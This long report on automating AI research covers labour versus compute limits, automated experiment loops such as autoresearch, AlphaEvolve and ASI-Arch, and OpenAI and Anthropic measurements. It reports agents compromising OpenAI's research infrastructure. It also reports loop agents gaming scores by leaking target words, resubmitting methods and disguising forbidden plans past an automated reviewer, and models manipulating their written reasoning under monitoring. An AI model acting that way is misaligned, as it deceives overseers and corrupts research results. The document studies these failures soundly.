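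- It requires that the inputs can replace each other at least a little. Under the strict minimum formula with runs of one fixed size, a thrifty lab would buy exactly enough staff for its GPUs, and 1% more of either alone would add nothing.

OpenAI's recent choices may be more informative than the averages. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. GPUs that are running coding agents can't be used for experiments, so OpenAI evidently thought the extra labour was worth giving up some compute for experiments. This supports the second premise, although the share may have been tiny at the start, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its size.

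A lab could measure the two limits directly by randomly varying how much staff and computing power each team gets and comparing the teams' progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in the test, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

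### What researchers say

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies, all as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, how much faster AI would progress overall, and how much various improvements to experiments would contribute.

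| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress | Experiments without bugs | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 30% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
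| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 5% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

The median estimate is that 900 times the labour would speed up overall progress to only about 3.3 times the normal pace. Most of the researchers said the main reason was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of runs, so more labour would not speed things up enormously. Researcher 4 expected the gain to shrink over time, with three years' worth of progress coming ten times as fast but ten years' worth still taking three or four years.

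Still, if progress depended only on GPUs, 900 times the labour would not speed it up at all. The researchers thought the copies would get more out of the same GPUs through better designs and fewer bugs, which they defined broadly enough to include experiments based on a misguided question. An elasticity of about 0.18 would turn 900 times the labour into the median estimate, since 900^0.18 ≈ 3.4. That is about half the elasticity implied by a salary share of one third, as one would expect if each additional helper contributes less than the one before. The comparison is loose, because overall progress also comes from larger training runs.

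For small experiments, by contrast, the researchers interviewed said that the time needed to write the code is usually the limit, so faster coding would allow many more runs. One thought that talent limits fine-tuning more than computing power does. Large experiments lose little time to bugs, because labs usually try them at a smaller scale first. This matches the division in the formula, but the evidence comes from five people whom Forethought knew through professional networks. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

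In the interviews described earlier, Owen (2024, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*) also asked how much staff time agents could save on tasks such as replacing a model's attention mechanism with a variant that needs less compute and measuring the result. One participant had spent at least a month on such variants in a single project and thought that an agent able to do the task would do 60% of the work. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". These answers are about working hours and don't show whether any GPUs stood idle in the meantime.

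More recent opinion is mixed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. These answers concerned the path to fully automated research, so they are only indirect evidence about what limits experiments now. One scientist at a frontier lab, speaking about the present, called human time "a very key constraint on progress", but expected the constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers.

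A small test with agents also found that more computing power doesn't always help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes how Codex carried out eight research projects that needed GPUs, first on A6000 cards and then on eight much faster H100s, with a matched budget. The resulting papers' average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limit. The scores came from an automated reviewer that rates agents' papers more generously than human reviewers do, and the projects were far below frontier scale. The result fits the view that small experiments depend more on whoever designs them than on the hardware.

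### Why labs don't simply hire more people

If staff time limits the number of small experiments, a lab with billions of dollars could hire more staff. Another 500 researchers, at an assumed $1 million a year each, would cost OpenAI $500 million, a ninth of its estimated experiment budget for 2024. If they worked as well as the existing 500, the staff could handle twice as many runs. Either staff time is not much of a limit, or $500 million would buy less of it than assumed here.

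Labs have hired very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. The world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Labs apparently wanted more of both, which suggests that neither is the only scarce resource.

Hiring may not close the gap, partly because the right people are scarce. Chen told Core Memory that everyone knows who is in the talent pool. He said that Meta approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. He imagined Meta having something like $10 billion a year to spend on talent. This competition is mostly for people whom companies trust to choose the right experiments, so it suggests a shortage of research taste more than a shortage of people to run experiments. OpenAI also adds to the pool by training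 hires with no formal background in machine learning, though Chen told Latent Space that it usually takes six months to a year to see who will have the most impact.

More staff also means more coordination. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that extra researchers may create work for each other, such as code review, and that development can slow down as a team grows. In the formula, k falls as S rises. If doubling the illustrative lab's staff reduced each person's capacity from 100 runs to 70, the total would rise from 50,000 to 70,000 instead of 100,000.

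Labs may also keep their core teams small to protect their secrets. Each new employee learns some of the lab's methods and may later take them to a competitor. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that labs could keep their advantages secret, partly because people change jobs. The link to team size is an inference, since no interviewee gave secrecy as a reason for hiring fewer people.

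These replies are weakest for routine coding, because competent programmers are much easier to find than research leaders. Even so, a newcomer needs help from people who already know the code, and the lab is short of their time. Agents would avoid some of these problems. A lab can run as many copies of a good agent as its chips allow, and it doesn't lose them to competitors. The coordination problem remains as long as people have to review the agents' work.

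### Safety restrictions

A lab's own safety rules can stop it from running an experiment even when it has the people, GPUs and time. This happened at OpenAI in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with many additional restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

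The restrictions changed the purpose of experiments as well as their number. Between July 20 and August 6, reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra, the new model at the centre of the restrictions, used most of their GPU time to test improvements to safety and security.

On August 7, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to further rules that allowed researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

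These percentages imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing as Astra in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Astra's share therefore fell from roughly a quarter to a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. The rules strongly limited experiments on Astra but barely changed the total computing used for experiments and training.

OpenAI's explanation is that researchers found other uses for the GPUs, and its staff report the same anecdotally. They did so within a week, which suggests that other work was already waiting for computing power. But OpenAI published GPU allocations, not the number of runs, so teams may have expanded experiments already under way instead of starting new ones. It is also unclear how much researchers can learn about Astra from an experiment on another model.

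## How an automated experiment loop works

Staff time is a limit mainly for small experiments, many of which AI agents can already run without help. They usually do so in an *automated experiment loop*, a program in which an agent proposes a change, tests it, scores the result, keeps or drops the change, and repeats. A person writes the instructions and the scoring code beforehand and reads the results afterwards. While the loop runs, the number of experiments depends on the computer rather than on anyone's working hours.

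### Automated search before language models

Parts of the loop are much older than language models. One is *random search* over hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. The researcher gives each setting a range, and a program draws combinations at random, trains a model with each and reports the best. With n runs, the chance of trying at least one of the best 5% of combinations is 1 − 0.95^n, which reaches 95% at 59 runs, however many settings there are. A regular grid often does worse. If only one of three settings matters, a 64-run grid with four values per setting tests only four values of the one that matters, while 64 random runs test 64.

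Random search takes no account of its own results, but *Bayesian search* does. After each run, the program updates a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule is to try next the combination x with the highest expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)],

where f(x) is the uncertain score of x and f* is the best score so far. A combination can rank high because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is very uncertain.

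*Neural architecture search* applies the same idea to the design of the network instead of its settings. The researcher lists the permitted building blocks and the ways to connect them, and a program assembles candidates, trains them and uses the results to find better ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that such a program only selects among designs that people have already defined. It can't, for example, add a kind of layer that isn't on the list.

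A language-model agent can change any line of the training code instead of choosing from a fixed list of options. It can also look up a paper or read an error message to find out why a run crashed. Researchers disagree about how new this is. Andrej Karpathy published a loop of this kind in March 2026, and some critics replied that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the collective name for the older methods. Kahn (2026) reports the exchange in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, an article for Fortune. Karpathy called the old architecture search useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and has access to the internet.

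A Stanford experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to let a model invent new algorithms as well as tune settings. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose and test hundreds of improvements to two training programs. They sorted the ideas into new algorithms and changes to existing settings, which a hyperparameter search could also have made. The best new algorithm beat the best change of settings in four of the six pairings of model and program, tied in one and lost in one. The margins varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's best new algorithm for pretraining reached a prediction error of 3.141, hardly better than the 3.147 it reached by tuning.

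### One turn of the loop

Karpathy's program, called autoresearch, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. According to the blog Garry's List, it has three files. The first prepares the training text and never changes. The second, about 630 lines of Python, defines and trains a small language model, and the agent may edit it freely. In the third, the user tells the agent in plain language what to try and what to leave alone. One turn of the loop has six steps:

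1. *Propose.* The agent reads the instructions, the current code and the record of earlier runs, and chooses a change, such as a smaller batch.
2. *Edit.* It writes the change into the training file. In a large codebase this takes longer, because the agent first has to inspect the code and find the right file, as the survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes.
3. *Run.* The program trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, whatever the change.
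4. *Score.* It measures the model's prediction error on text outside the training set.
5. *Keep or revert.* If the error has fallen, the new code becomes the starting point for the next turn. Otherwise the agent restores the old version.
6. *Record.* The agent logs the change and its result, including crashes, and returns to the first step.

Every run lasts five minutes, so the agent can compare larger and smaller models on the same training time. A slower design trains on less text in that time. The results apply only to the GPU used, because a faster one would fit more training into five minutes, and a different design might then do best.

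### Seven hundred runs in two days

One GPU can complete about 12 five-minute runs an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. Karpathy let the agent work for about two days, and Kahn reports that it made 700 runs and found 20 changes that improved training, or about one for every 35 runs. (At 12 an hour, 700 runs take 58 hours, so either the two days are approximate or some runs crashed early.) freeCodeCamp notes that the gains added up. When Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger but still small model, it trained 11% faster, an average of about half a percent per change.

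If the agent used a single GPU throughout, the GPU time cost about $120 at $2 an hour, a fifth of the price of one standard SmolLM3 ablation. That excludes the cost of running the agent.

The hit rate is a poor guide to what a frontier lab could expect, because it depends on how well people have already tuned the starting code. In another autoresearch session, which Garry's List reproduces, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18%. Most adjusted settings, such as raising learning rates and lengthening the slowdown phase at the end. Some of the 20 changes in the long session may also have been lucky, since a search over hundreds of noisy runs tends to produce some false positives. The 11% gain on a second model is better evidence of real improvement than the number of changes kept.

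A run that lasts only minutes can show that a change makes a small model learn faster at the start of training, and it can reveal bad settings and broken code with very little compute. But SmolLM3's main run used 3.3 million times as many GPU-hours as one of these short runs, and its worst fault appeared only after a trillion tokens.

Short runs can even favour settings that are wrong for longer ones. In the 83-run session, the agent kept a change that halved the batch size, which lets the network make more adjustments in five minutes. By the StepFun formula given earlier, the best batch size doubles whenever the training text grows about 3.4-fold, so a lab that trained the same model for longer would soon have to reverse the change.

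Karpathy thinks all frontier labs will use such loops. He said a lab could have a swarm of agents tune small models, then test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. He acknowledged that this is much harder with a frontier lab's code, which is orders of magnitude longer than his 630 lines, but called the difficulty "just engineering".

### From a single path to a population

Autoresearch starts every attempt from the best version of the code so far. If two changes help only in combination, the loop will probably miss them, because it discards the first before it tries the second. Evolutionary search reduces this problem by keeping many versions at once.

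The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which maintains a population of programs, each a possible solution to the user's problem. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. The highest-scoring versions then join the population. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the procedure in detail.

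The population could fill up with near-copies of one good program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve uses methods such as islands and MAP-Elites, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Islands are groups of programs that evolve separately. MAP-Elites sorts programs by properties such as length and keeps the best of each kind.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a low-level routine for multiplying matrices, by 23%, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply the kernel had taken around a twentieth of training time. On a final run as expensive as GPT-4.5's, a 1% saving would be about $4 million. AlphaEvolve took days to optimise a kernel, which had previously taken experts weeks. Google Cloud also reports that a scheduling method from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's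 worldwide computing resources.

Kernels suit an automated experiment loop unusually well. A program can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. It tests the same kernel the lab will use, so the gain doesn't have to carry over from a small model to a large one.

Other problems need much more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. In such cases, the loop saves people time on each attempt, but they spend some of that time working on the scorer.

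AlphaEvolve's method doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that evolves programs in separate populations, called islands. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

Si and colleagues used evolutionary search to find better ways to train models. One task was to pretrain a 124-million-parameter model faster. The other was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each idea, a language model drafted ten versions of the code change in parallel and could correct each draft up to twice. A scheduler then sent the first usable version to the GPUs.

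All ideas in the first batch were new. In the second, half combined the strengths of earlier successes and half had to differ from what the model had already tried. The share of new ideas shrank after that. Each language model had about ten batches, totaling 500 ideas on the mathematics task and 800 on pretraining.

On mathematics, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same task reached 68.8%. The search also cut pretraining time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly kept improving as the search went on. All three were released in 2025, and newer models might do better.

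Si and colleagues also found that their search, run as three successive batches of 80 ideas, gave a much better result than 240 ideas generated independently. Part of the benefit came from waiting for earlier results, because later batches could build on them.

### Stopping early and promoting winners

A loop can save a lot of compute by ending the runs of bad candidates early and reserving longer runs for the best candidates. Xu and colleagues' system, ASI-Arch, did both when it searched for improvements to linear attention, a family of attention mechanisms whose compute use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

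Before each run, ASI-Arch compares the proposal with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-repeats. It also checks the code for errors. During training, a monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline design, DeltaNet, or whose prediction error is suspiciously low. Candidates that do well are then tested in larger models. The table gives compute per run as parameters times tokens, relative to the first stage.

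| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute per run | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1 | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 17 | About 150 |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 975 | 5 |

The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for exploration, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. Of the 1,773 candidates, 1,350 beat DeltaNet in the first stage. In the second stage, 105 of 150 achieved what Xu and colleagues call state-of-the-art results. The best finalist averaged 52.01 across 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

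The paper was originally titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. A lead of less than one point over the baseline hardly justifies that comparison. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40% more memory. A fixed time limit like the one in autoresearch would have penalized their slower training, because they would process only 10 to 12 billion tokens in the time DeltaNet needs for 15 billion. ASI-Arch instead gave every design the same number of tokens.

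Xu and colleagues also emphasise that the number of winning designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This shows that the hit rate held steady, but not that the winners kept getting better at the same rate. A lab can also use only one or a few of the winners in a model.

Better evidence for the method is that its design rules also improved results in three other families of networks, by 0.14 to 2.05 points. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37.4% of its attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system. Both systems used the same language model and had 120 attempts, so the checks around the model made a large difference.

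### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has given every new Claude model the same optimisation task, so the models can be compared over time. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

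Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. For example, people had already made the code in Si and colleagues' pretraining task 17 times as fast as the baseline. The comparison between models is more informative and shows that agents have become much better at this kind of search within a year.

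In a more open-ended project, Anthropic studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how far the strong model's performance rose from that of its weak supervisor (0%) to the level it would reach if trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

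Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went on to test ten problems with the behaviour of language models, such as deception and flattery. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

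share closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (best possible score − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on the fourth, the ordinary average is 67.5% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for complete failure on one benchmark by doing well on the others. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

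The best methods worked on all ten problems and on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers to propose their own methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960. A researcher received $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

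The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. In practice, though, a researcher without an automated loop may not have time for 150 attempts. The study also shows how much a series of trials can achieve when running them takes little effort.

Sharing results seemed to help the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents posted their findings, the score on one problem fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial literature survey lowered a score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run. Adding agents may help less. VentureBeat describes a network on which 35 agents ran 333 autoresearch experiments in a night, fewer than ten each, whereas one agent with a good GPU can run about 100.

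### How loops fail

The agent in a loop may find a way to raise the score without improving the model. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, agents several times changed the attention mechanism in a way that gave the model access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then rewrote the test to supply the text one token at a time. ASI-Arch discards any candidate whose prediction error falls more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that the candidate has a similar leak.

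Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Cheating brought an agent into the top three only once, through repeated submissions. The rate of cheating is low, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to check, results may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

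Agents can overfit to the score without cheating. When the agents in Chen and colleagues' study had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. ASI-Arch used a wider set of tests and had a milder form of the same problem. Its five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones. A third of the score that guided the search came from a language model's opinion of each design, including its elegance and novelty.

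Loops also tend to try variations of the same few ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which was already a common approach in the literature. Two further agents had to propose methods that a language model rated as novel. One of the resulting methods did much better in a broader test of behaviour and the other did worse, so variety doesn't guarantee better results. But a loop that stays close to published methods is unlikely to find a new one.

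Training the agent on its own results can make this narrowing much worse. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas for pretraining. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at first, and 119 after 68 rounds. The average idea improved, mostly because simple changes are less likely to crash. The best idea in each batch showed no clear improvement, even though the training used about 8,700 ideas, eleven times as many as the evolutionary search with a stronger model.

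The last weakness is that all these searches used very small runs, as the table shows. Except for the ASI-Arch total, the GPU-hours are calculated from run length and the number of GPUs, without accounting for runs that stopped early.

| Search | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, long session | 700 | 0.08 | 58 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,601 | 0.5 | 800 |
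| Si and colleagues, pretraining, one language model | 800 | 3.3 | 2,700 |
| ASI-Arch, exploration stage | 1,773 | 5.6 | 10,000 |

The smallest experiments in the estimate for OpenAI each use 0.1% as much computing as GPT-4.5's final run, or about 200,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly 15 times as much as all four searches together.

Some gains hold up better than others at larger scale. Si and colleagues didn't test whether theirs did. Of ASI-Arch's five finalists, four still clearly beat DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters, while the fifth led by only 0.07 points. Chen and colleagues' methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search, though all of these models were small by frontier standards. The agents' solution to the weak-supervisor problem, which closed 97% of the gap, didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

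One way around the problem is to run the loop on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in a simulated audit, close to the released model's 72%. The agent tested just over 50 solutions in 60 hours, less than one an hour.

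## What labs have automated so far, and what people still do

Most of the loops in the last section ran on small models, with scoring rules people had written beforehand. Work at a frontier lab is messier, and outsiders rely on the labs to report how much of it agents have taken over. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed measurements in 2026. Only one of the figures below counts experiments, and the others describe what agents do or what staff think of them.

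| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: experiments per active experimenter | Record high, August 2026 | Experiments |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Time that agents spend running |
| OpenAI: median researcher's use of agents | $2,400 a day, October 2026 | Tokens, at list prices |
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete alone | 46%, October 2026 | Finished tasks of all kinds |
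| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines of code |
| Anthropic: output compared with working without AI | 4 times, March 2026 | Staff's own estimates |
| Anthropic: R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | Division of labour |

### Experiments and activity at OpenAI

The number of experiments per active experimenter is the best evidence that people now get more experiments done, although OpenAI's computing power grew at the same time. This average counts a five-minute test the same as a month-long run, so if agents mostly add short tests, it can rise steeply with little change in the number of major experiments. It also depends on who counts as an active experimenter. When agents make it easy for an engineer to run a first experiment or two, the total goes up but the average may go down.

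The 3.1 agent-workdays measure running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts them into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday, about the same as one agent per person running around the clock. Before June 2026, agents still ran for fewer total hours than people worked. As eWeek points out, the ratio doesn't show that research became 3.1 times as productive. An agent that spends all night on a mistaken approach adds as much running time as one that spends all night finding a serious bug.

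Spending on agents has grown quickly. In mid-August, OpenAI put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000, at the prices outside customers pay. By October, according to OpenAI's November update, these figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the $1 million a year assumed earlier, a researcher costs about $4,000 per working day, so the heaviest users' agents cost several times as much as the users do.

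These figures also allow a rough lower limit on OpenAI's research inference. Half the researchers use at least $2,400 a day and a tenth use at least $23,000, so the average is at least

0.4 × $2,400 + 0.1 × $23,000 = $3,260.

For 500 people and 250 working days, that comes to about $400 million a year, or just under 2% of the $22.5 billion estimated earlier for OpenAI's experiments and other R&D computing in 2026. The real amount could be several times as large, because the calculation puts every user at the bottom of their bracket and the staff has probably grown. But running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price.

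Researchers have also changed what they use agents for. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This probably saves human bandwidth that the count of agent-hours doesn't measure, since a researcher who waits a day for help can't do much with the experiment in the meantime.

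### How often agents finish a task

Success rates are more informative than running time. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The gap between monitoring and launching may arise because monitoring mainly requires noticing when something goes wrong, while a launch fails if any of many settings is wrong.

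A little arithmetic shows how much time such rates might save. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails, the average human time per task is

20 minutes + (1 − q) × 3 hours,

where q is the agent's success rate. At 23%, this is 2.6 hours, hardly less than doing everything by hand. At 46% it is just under two hours, and at 79% just under one. A doubling of the success rate from 23% to 46% therefore reduces the human time by only a quarter.

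The real saving is probably larger, because people can often rescue a failing attempt. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The success rates came from an AI classifier, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks are harder than average, the published rates are too high.

In a survey for the November update, researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

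The two answers also provide a check on the earlier estimate of how much staff and computing power matter. Assume that research effort is proportional to compute^a × labour^b, with a + b = 1. A team that would accept either loss must find them equally costly, so

0.7^a = 0.6^b,

which gives a ≈ 0.59 and b ≈ 0.41. The earlier estimate from spending was about two thirds for everything other than salaries and one third for staff. Both methods suggest that computing power matters somewhat more than people's time, but that neither is in surplus. The survey was hypothetical, though, and nobody had to make the trade.

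### Anthropic's measurements

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more for all code, including scripts and experimental code, which matter most for the number of experiments. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

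The estimate of four times the output comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees on research teams. They compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without any AI model, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. OpenAI's researchers, who answered a different question, implied a gain less than half as large.

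Anthropic also measures how often Claude completes a coding session without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude model judged the sessions. In one such case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally take a person two to three days. Agents that can do this remove delays from experiments that people have already designed.

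In September, Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the main levels. At AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works fully autonomously, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains as identifying a problem, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it without anyone's involvement. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

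The index describes how people and agents share the work, not how much they get done, so the rise from 1% to 26% in six months may not mean more experiments. A lab could move every task from AL3 to AL4 without running any more experiments. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders may later check it, because the company plans to give third-party evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

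### Decisions that stay with people

According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to study and which findings to follow up, and they decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the tokens that agents produce. That is only limited evidence that people do the planning, because a decision takes few words whoever makes it.

Agents can make it harder to choose what to pursue, because they produce more options. Employees at Anthropic now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, so someone has to turn most of them down. Bad choices are also expensive for large runs, which can cost millions of dollars each.

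Code review is a more routine burden. An engineer who spent 10% of the day reviewing code in 2024 would spend 80% of it reviewing eight times as much code, if each line still took as long to review. Anthropic uses an automated reviewer to reduce the load. The company tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed these bugs, so the result shows that the tool adds something to human review, but not that it can replace human reviewers.

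People can't check everything that agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month, or roughly a thousand per agent per day. Automated monitors examine the agents' actions for dangerous behaviour. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Raj. A researcher who wants to know whether an experiment was sound needs other checks, such as repeating the run or reading the code.

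OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to limit progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his view that labs can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to check its intentions. Some models can manipulate that reasoning, and sometimes they complete complex tasks without writing any. A lab with this problem would have to slow down even if its agents could do every research task, because people couldn't be sure what the agents had done.

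### Two papers that their judges rejected

The labs' own figures give little evidence of how well agents do research when nobody has defined success in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. The agent received the main question of each paper and had to write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

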